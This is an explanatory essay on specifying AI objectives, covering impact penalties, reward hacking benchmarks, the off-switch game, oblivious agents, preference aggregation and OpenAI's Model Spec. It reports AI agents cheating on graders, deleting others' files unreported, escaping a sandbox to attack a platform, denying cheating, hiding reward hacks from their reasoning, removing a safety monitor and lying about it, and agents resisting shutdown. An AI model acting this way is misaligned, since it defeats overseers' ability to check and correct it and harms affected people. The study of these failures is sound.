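A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its measure leaves out, such as breaking a vase on the way to a dirty square. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that somehow keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy then raises utility too. But in the content example, diversity and well-being would have to stay at 7, leaving no resources to increase revenue or engagement. The system could do no harm, but it also couldn't raise utility from 16 to 20.

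It is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein therefore proposed in 2017 to penalise an AI for its overall impact. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities of different states of the world differ from what they would have been if the AI had never existed. This is the same kind of default distribution that optimization power requires. The agent maximises

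performance − λ · (difference from the default),

where λ determines the weight of the penalty.

For a simple version, suppose the penalty counts the things in a room that are different because of the robot. A clean square counts as one change and a broken vase as another. Cleaning a square is worth up to 1,000 points, and breaking the vase gets the robot to the dirt two steps sooner, which is worth 2 points. What the robot does depends on λ:

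| λ | Best plan for the robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | Break the vase and clean the floor |
| 100 | Go around the vase and clean the floor |
| 2,000 | Do nothing |

A value of 100 works here, but only because we know what everything is worth. The penalty weights a precious vase and a dead leaf equally. To weight them properly, the designer would have to list what people care about, and the penalty was meant to make that list unnecessary. The default can also cause trouble. If a cat knocks the vase off a shelf and the robot catches it, the rescue counts as an impact because the vase is intact only because of the robot.

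Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep revising the measure. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of something the measure omits for a tiny gain in the measure, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and gives up omitted attributes only when this frees resources for measured ones. The person then revises the measure to cover the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources these take up. As long as the world hasn't changed too much since the last revision, raising the measure also raises true utility.

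For the content system, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to measure at first. The person should intervene when all four attributes reach 5, where utility is highest. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies can produce the best possible state. At each stage, the proxy contains only the attribute people care about most and the one they care about least, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged.

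This requires the person to notice changes in the attributes outside the proxy and to react before the robot has changed the world too much. The robot must also let the person change its objective.

### Cheating by current AI agents

AI developers often grade agents with automatic checks, such as tests that a program has to pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The dumping robot and many AI agents do this.

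Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. The results include:

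| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with publicly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This increased free space, as the task required, but the task did not measure the harm to the other team. Gray Swan's category therefore includes harmful side effects as well as attempts to fool a grader.

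The percentages are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and cheated least, so greater capability does not automatically lead to more cheating.

An agent's circumstances can matter as much as the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents had an empty team record and knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents even copied a cheat labeled "rejected". The habit carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70%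 among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a group.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

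Cheating is also difficult to detect. Efroni points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. Asking the agent is not enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

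Google found that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts can hide them instead. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. It was a small run that did not produce any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

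- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If reward hacking itself also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty depended on whether the model wrote about them. This is the same mistake as rewarding a robot for dirt, and it also makes cheating harder to detect, because developers read a model's reasoning to find out when it cheats. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

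The released version of Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. But Dragan and Popa report that the model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

### Intelligent machines and beneficial machines

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and beneficial to the extent that we can expect them to achieve ours. The dumping robot is intelligent in this sense, at least in its tiny world, because it finds the best way to collect points, but it is not beneficial because the floor stays dirty.

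Russell and Norvig's definition of rationality covers only the first property, because it takes the performance measure as given, whether or not the designer has chosen it well. The word "desirable" may wrongly suggest that the definition also covers the second, since people do not desire a floor that is dirty half the time.

Russell therefore criticises the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If the objective is wrong, a more intelligent machine may do more harm. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. The fourth edition of his textbook with Norvig adopts this view.

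### A robot that asks first

Suppose a robot finds a piece of paper on the floor. It is probably rubbish, in which case removing it would gain the owner 1 point. But it may be a note the owner needs, in which case removing it would lose the owner 5 points. The robot can also ask, which subtracts 0.1 points for interrupting the owner. Let q be the probability that the paper is a note, and assume the owner always answers correctly.

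| Action | Expected value | If q = 10% | If q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the paper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it | (1 − q) − 5q | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Ask first | (1 − q) − 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When q is 10%, the robot should ask, even though removing the paper immediately would do more good than harm on average. Asking is better than removing it whenever 5q is more than 0.1, which means q is above 2%. A robot whose measure only counts clean squares has no reason to ask, but the uncertain robot asks because the owner knows something about the robot's objective that the robot doesn't.

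The same reasoning gives the robot grounds to let people switch it off. If the owner reaches for the switch as the robot is about to remove the paper, this suggests that the paper is a note. When q is 10%, the robot can expect 0.9 points if it leaves the decision to an owner who always stops it at the right time, and 0.4 if it prevents the owner from interfering. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this situation as the "off-switch game".

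How much the robot should defer depends on how well the owner chooses. If the owner presses the switch at random half the time, deferring is worth only 0.2 points, so the robot would do better ignoring the switch. Since real people make mistakes, the robot needs a realistic model of how their behaviour relates to what they want.

### When the uncertainty runs out

Yudkowsky objects that the robot's uncertainty may not last, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The robot learns from every answer, and once it has learned all it can from people, it expects to gain nothing by asking them or letting them switch it off, so it will act on its own conclusions. In the example, this happens when q falls below 2%.

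Russell replies that a machine that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to keep asking. This holds in the example as long as the robot's probabilities are accurate. If 1% of papers are notes, the robot loses 10 points by asking about 100 papers, but only 5 by removing them all without asking, because it makes one mistake. A good assistant also eventually stops asking about every piece of paper.

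The problem is more serious if the robot is certain of something false. Suppose its designer never considered that a piece of paper might matter to anyone, so q is zero from the start. By the ordinary rules of probability, no evidence can then raise q. If the owner shouts "Stop!", the robot has to explain it some other way, for example as a mistake by the owner, and has no reason to obey. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors of this kind can make an agent that is uncertain about its objective resist being switched off.

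Designers can reduce this risk by giving the robot a wide range of possible preferences to consider and never ruling out the true ones. They could also reserve some probability for reasons they haven't thought of. If the robot assigns a 3% chance that the owner needs the paper for some unknown reason, it will still ask. But designers have to choose the 3% and decide how quickly it should fall as the owner approves more removals.

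This improves on a fixed measure because the designer does not have to know the right measure in advance, and only has to avoid excluding it. However, an attribute missing from every measure the robot considers has the same effect as one missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy. The example is also simpler than most real cases because the robot has only one owner, so it does not have to handle disagreement between people.

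### Hiding the objective from the agent

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an "oblivious agent" that tries not to find out what its objective is. Part of its utility function is hidden. The agent can submit a possible state of the world and get a score for it, but three restrictions apply:

- It cannot examine or change the hidden function.
- It forgets the score of the state it has chosen as soon as it decides to act.
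- It cannot delete anything else from its memory.

Let h be the hidden score of a state, and k the amount the agent knows about the hidden function. Its full utility is

u = h − k,

so it loses points by learning about its own objective. It could work out something about the hidden function by studying its past choices, but it avoids doing this because it could never delete the knowledge.

The agent gains unwanted knowledge mainly when people correct it. If it does something they dislike, they will explain what it did wrong, which reveals something about the hidden function. To avoid this, the agent has to predict what its designers would approve of and do that. Garcia argues that this works for any hidden function, even one unrelated to what the designers want.

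Suppose a harmful shortcut has a hidden score of 10 and an action that people approve of has a hidden score of 2. After the shortcut, people correct the agent with probability p, and what it learns from the correction makes it lose k points. The shortcut is then worth 10 − pk on average. If k is 20, the agent should take the approved action when p is above 40% and the shortcut when p is lower. If the designer raises k to 1,000, the agent should take the shortcut only when p is below 0.8%.

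Garcia uses this reasoning to argue that such an agent would not deceive people or stop them from switching it off. Unless the agent is certain of success, a large enough penalty makes the attempt not worth the risk. Oblivious agents could also learn from one another. If one tries to stop another, the agent being stopped can infer that they disagree about what people want, and may improve its own estimate.

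Russell's agent tries to work out what people want because its objective is to satisfy their preferences, while Garcia's does so only to avoid correction. This makes Garcia's proposal more vulnerable to harm that people do not notice. If p is zero, the shortcut is worth 10 points regardless of k. Google's training run illustrates this risk, since the model learned to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

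Garcia expects the method to work better as agents become more intelligent, because they will understand people's intentions more accurately. But this understanding would also help an agent deceive people, so the penalty might have to grow as the agent improves. Another weakness, which Garcia acknowledges, is that the agent's best strategy may be to change what people want so that they approve of whatever gives it a high score. Garcia ran no experiments, believing that no agent in 2024 understood other minds well enough for a test.

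## Whose preferences count, and values that are not about outcomes

Russell wants machines to satisfy human preferences, but people want different things. The measure that *Intelligent Agents* suggests for the automated taxi combines the interests of several groups. The passenger benefits from short trips, other drivers from not being disturbed, and the company from profit.

Suppose the taxi takes a passenger to an airport 10 km away by a 30 km route. At $2 per km, the company collects $60 instead of $20, and the passenger misses a flight.

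| Whose preferences define success | Verdict on the detour |
|---|---|
| The company that designed the taxi | Brilliant, if it only wants fares, because income triples |
| The passenger | Hopeless, because the trip costs $40 more and the flight is gone |
| Everyone affected | Bad, because the $40 only changes hands, while the missed flight, fuel and extra traffic are real losses |
| The taxi itself | Perfect if its program maximises distance, terrible if it minimises travel time |

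The taxi drives the same way in every row. The taxi's own preferences are the least convincing standard, because a mistake in its program would change the standard along with the behaviour. A buyer will naturally care about the passenger's preferences, while a city that licenses taxis should consider everyone's.

Even one passenger's preferences may not give a fixed standard. A taxi could show advertisements for a casino until the passenger wanted to go there, and then satisfy that wish. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish such a system from one that respects people's choices. One remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they were better informed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because people's values can change for reasons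 other than becoming better informed. For example, someone may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or grow used to an oppressive situation.

### Whether a goal can be unintelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

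The best argument for this view is that knowledge and planning are useful for any goal. If someone changes the taxi's destination from the airport to the end of a pier, its route planner works just as well. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis follows partly from his definition. He says "almost" because, for instance, a very simple agent cannot have a goal it lacks the concepts to represent.

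Derek Parfit gave the best-known example against the view that preferences themselves cannot be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about pain as other people do, except when it will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Monday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes. He has no false beliefs and plans well. If his preference is still irrational, people can be irrational in what they want as well as in how they pursue it.

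Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly criticise expected utility theory for covering only the choice of means and not, for example, how to value human and animal lives. They also cite the argument that "intelligence" is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health" or "beauty".

Bostrom can accept that the man's preference is irrational, because an agent with such a preference could still be extremely good at satisfying it. Some people hope that a very intelligent machine would discover what is right and then do it, which would require that moral truths exist and that knowing them would motivate the machine.

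Russell and Norvig take the measure as given, so their definition is consistent with Bostrom's view. Parfit's example also shows that a measure leaves out the reasons for a goal, which we need to know to judge whether the goal is foolish. A vacuum robot that ignores dirt on Tuesdays may have a sensible goal if the house is empty that day.

### Combining several people's rankings

If everyone affected counts, someone has to combine their preferences. Suppose three housemates share a vacuum robot and have to decide when it runs:

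| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
| Ben | Afternoon | Night | Morning |
| Cleo | Night | Morning | Afternoon |

Morning beats afternoon 2–1 with the votes of Ana and Cleo, afternoon beats night 2–1 with those of Ana and Ben, and night beats morning 2–1 with those of Ben and Cleo. Each housemate's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the housemates vote on two times and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides when the robot runs.

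The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule completely avoids such difficulties. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Then no rule that turns their rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
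- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y.
- **No dictator:** there is no one whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Majority voting fails because its result is not always transitive. Giving two points for each first choice and one for each second always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. Suppose three people rank morning first, afternoon second and night third, while two others rank afternoon first, night second and morning third. Afternoon wins by 7 points to 6. If those two move night to last place, morning wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether morning is better than afternoon.

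Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because it assumes that one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's. An AI could also consider how much each person cares:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 16 |

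Afternoon now wins. But utilities have no fixed unit, so we could just as well double all of Cleo's numbers. The totals then become 20, 18 and 26, and night wins. Someone has to decide how much a point for Cleo is worth compared with a point for Ana, because we can't work that out from their choices between gambles.

A similar problem arises when one person judges how good a state is overall. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) treat values such as welfare, equality and freedom as if each were a voter. These values may not be measurable on the same kind of scale. For example, one might measure pleasure in units with a true zero but only rank experiences of beauty. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that several plausible conditions on combining such scales cannot all hold. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too narrow a view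 of measurement, so overall judgements may still be possible.

### Rich and poor, and people who may never exist

Russell and Norvig ask whether an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty is better than one where some live in plenty and others are very poor. They leave the answer to "the diligent reader". With ten people, the two economies might look like this:

| Measure | Everyone has 20 | Two have 80 and eight have 5 |
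|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 200 |
| Sum of square roots | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| What the poorest person has | 20 | 5 |

If each rich person had 130 instead, the unequal economy would have the higher total, 300 to 200, but the equal one would still score higher on the other two measures. Using square roots also ranked the robot that cleaned steadily above the one that cleaned in bursts, but in that case the same household had both the good and the bad moments. In the unequal economy, what the rich have does not compensate the poor, so choosing a formula means taking a position on justice.

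The problem becomes harder when an action affects who will exist. Eckersley argues that this already matters for systems that help allocate medical resources, because their decisions affect how long people live and whether they have children. The paper reports a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people find unacceptable:

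- **The Repugnant Conclusion:** for any population of very happy people, a much larger one whose lives are barely worth living is better.
- **The Sadistic Conclusion:** adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people who are almost as happy as those already there.
- **The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** for any equally happy population, there is a better one of the same size that is less equal and less happy in total.
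- **Anti-Dominance:** one population can be better than another of the same size in which every person is happier.
- **Anti-Addition:** adding a group can make things worse when adding a larger and unhappier group would be better.
- **Extreme Priority:** no number of wonderful new lives can make up for one person's life going from barely worth living to slightly worse than nothing.

Maximising total happiness leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, since 200,000 people at a welfare level of 1 have twice the total of 1,000 people at level 100. Maximising the average leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, since adding 1,000 people at level 90 to the 1,000 at level 100 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person at level −1,000 lowers it only to 98.9.

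Another of Arrhenius's theorems is easier to follow step by step. Each population below seems at least as good as the one above it:

| Population | Why it seems at least as good |
|---|---|
| A million people at level 100 | Starting point |
| The same people at 101, plus a vast number at 1 | The original people gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| All of these people at 2 | There is no inequality, and the vast majority gain |
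| The same people at 3 | Everyone is better off |

The last population is therefore better than the first. But many people believe that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. If lives at level 3 are barely worth living, these judgements form a cycle.

An AI that learns its objective from people can still learn the circle, because supervisors comparing the populations two at a time may give these same answers. Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective. The system could leave some pairs unranked, or be, for example, 70% confident that one outcome is better than the other. For the version with unranked pairs, Eckersley proves that at least two of the principles that form a circle must become uncertain. If only the comparison between the first and last populations were uncertain, the other three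 steps would still imply that the last is better.

The system then has to act without a complete ranking. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the unranked options as equal. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can be worse than either choice, as when a hospital's system cannot rank two patients for the last bed and leaves it empty.

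### Options that cannot be ranked

Individuals can also have incomplete preferences for reasons other than ignorance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option but not consider them equally good.

A small bonus shows the difference. Someone who considered the two options exactly equal would choose to move if the move came with an extra $100, but someone who is torn between freedom and security probably still couldn't decide. No utility function u can represent this. If u(stay) = u(move), then

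u(move with $100) > u(stay),

which would mean that the person prefers to move.

Critics argue that a person with incomplete preferences could lose money for nothing. Such a person might exchange "move with $100" for "stay", since they prefer neither, and then exchange "stay" for "move", ending up $100 worse off. Elliott Thornley answers that they should never accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. A person who gave up "move with $100" would then refuse plain "move" and lose nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent doesn't need complete preferences.

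The rule requires memory, because whether to accept "move" depends on earlier offers. It also changes the definition of a rational agent, since there may be no action with the highest expected performance. The agent can only avoid actions that are worse than some available alternative, which may leave it with several options and no way to choose between them.

### Promises, rights and fair procedures

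Some values depend on how a state came about. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only available kidney, and one of them is the doctor's friend. The doctor could toss a coin or just choose the friend. If the friend would have won the toss, the same patient gets the kidney either way, but only the toss is fair. Secretly reading someone's diary may violate their privacy even if it has no further effects. Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

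One reply is to include such facts in the description of the outcome. Russell and Norvig score whole sequences of states, so their measure could give the taxi a point for collecting a passenger at the promised time. The economist Amartya Sen uses the term "comprehensive outcome" for a result that includes the process that led to it.

This works for simple cases, but rights and promises do not always behave like things to maximise. Suppose a taxi can prevent five other taxis from breaking their promises by breaking one of its own:

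| What loses a point | Taxi breaks its promise | Taxi keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Any taxi breaking a promise | −1 | −5 |
| This taxi breaking a promise | −1 | 0 |

If all broken promises count equally, the taxi should break its own promise when that prevents more broken promises elsewhere. Robert Nozick called the corresponding view about rights a "utilitarianism of rights". He objected that rights limit what we may do to people, even when violating them would prevent more violations elsewhere. If only the taxi's own promises count, it should keep its promise, as Nozick would want, but then each taxi has a different measure. The taxi should also still break one promise today if that would keep it from breaking five tomorrow. To forbid this, the measure has to count only promises that the taxi breaks now.

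By this stage, the measure is a rule of conduct written as a score. The definition still holds mathematically, because the taxi still maximises expected performance. But it no longer separates judging an agent by what happens in the world from judging it by how it behaves. Also, if the description of outcomes includes every action, any behaviour can be optimal under some measure.

The definition can still rule things out if each item in the description of a state is there for a reason. A broken promise qualifies because someone was relying on it, but "the taxi turned left at step 12" qualifies only if it matters to somebody.

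### Preferences or agreed standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI, which holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI should satisfy one person's preferences or a combination of many people's. The approach is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

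Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking does not record. Knowing only that a taxi passenger prefers the motorway to one country road isn't enough to predict which other roads they would like, but knowing that winding roads make them sick is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps: people judge the options by several values, weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

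Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn about general-purpose assistants that add up rewards from different tasks. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for cleaning a bare floor and 2 for cleaning a carpet. It has a reason to talk its owner into asking only for bare floors. Leaving the two requests unranked would remove this incentive, because the robot would try to do each job well without preferring either request. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

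They would align each AI system with standards for its role rather than with preferences, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. For a taxi, these might include taking a reasonable route and charging a fair price. The detour to the airport would then be a failure, no matter how much the company liked it.

There is a good case for keeping preferences in many situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually weigh cost against quality when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip, so a single score is adequate for a system limited to such tasks. People can also have preferences about promises and fair procedures. A measure based on preferences lets them decide how much these matter, whereas a standard for a role may impose other people's priorities.

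*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that rules for rational preferences that most people accept are easy to find. An AI that enforces such rules can support people's real interests instead of copying their oversights, such as circular choices. This argument supports transitivity better than completeness, because the person torn between two countries has not made an obvious mistake.

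*Position* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but argues that negotiation between people with harmful values may endorse those values. For instance, most people in a town might agree that taxis should refuse to carry members of a minority. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can remove. This would protect the minority, but someone would still have to decide what the minimum is.

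### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

AI companies already have to write such standards. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the version of 29 October 2026 is built around five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

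The values concern both results and conduct, as the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) shows:

| Value | Results | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Help people pursue what matters to them | Follow the rules on whose instructions take priority |
| Harm minimisation | Consider foreseeable consequences | Respect firm safety boundaries |
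| Honesty and transparency | | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Make people better able to understand and choose | Support people's own decisions |
| Care | Consider the circumstances of those affected | Follow social and professional norms |

The Spec settles many disagreements by giving people different levels of authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This avoids voting cycles by giving up something like Arrow's condition against dictators, because a higher authority can prevail whatever the others want. However, most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

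OpenAI's Model Spec does not allow a model to do whatever it predicts will leave the user most satisfied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example about an angry email that the user may later regret sending. Suppose the model is 90% sure of the regret. If only the result mattered, it might do best to pretend to send the email and delete it. Under the Spec, the model can point out the likely consequences and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

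Mowshowitz describes the five values as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what a model should do when the values conflict. The five values, like the taxi's list of good qualities, do not by themselves rank all the options.

He also regrets that users can now override guidance on controlling side effects. Side effects often affect people who gave no instructions, so the change moves some authority from everyone affected to the user, although he mentions a view that it makes no practical difference. OpenAI's limits on the most serious harms remain.

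OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. According to Constantin, the company disclosed a week before the update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A score based only on the agent's finished task could have missed both the removal and the lie.
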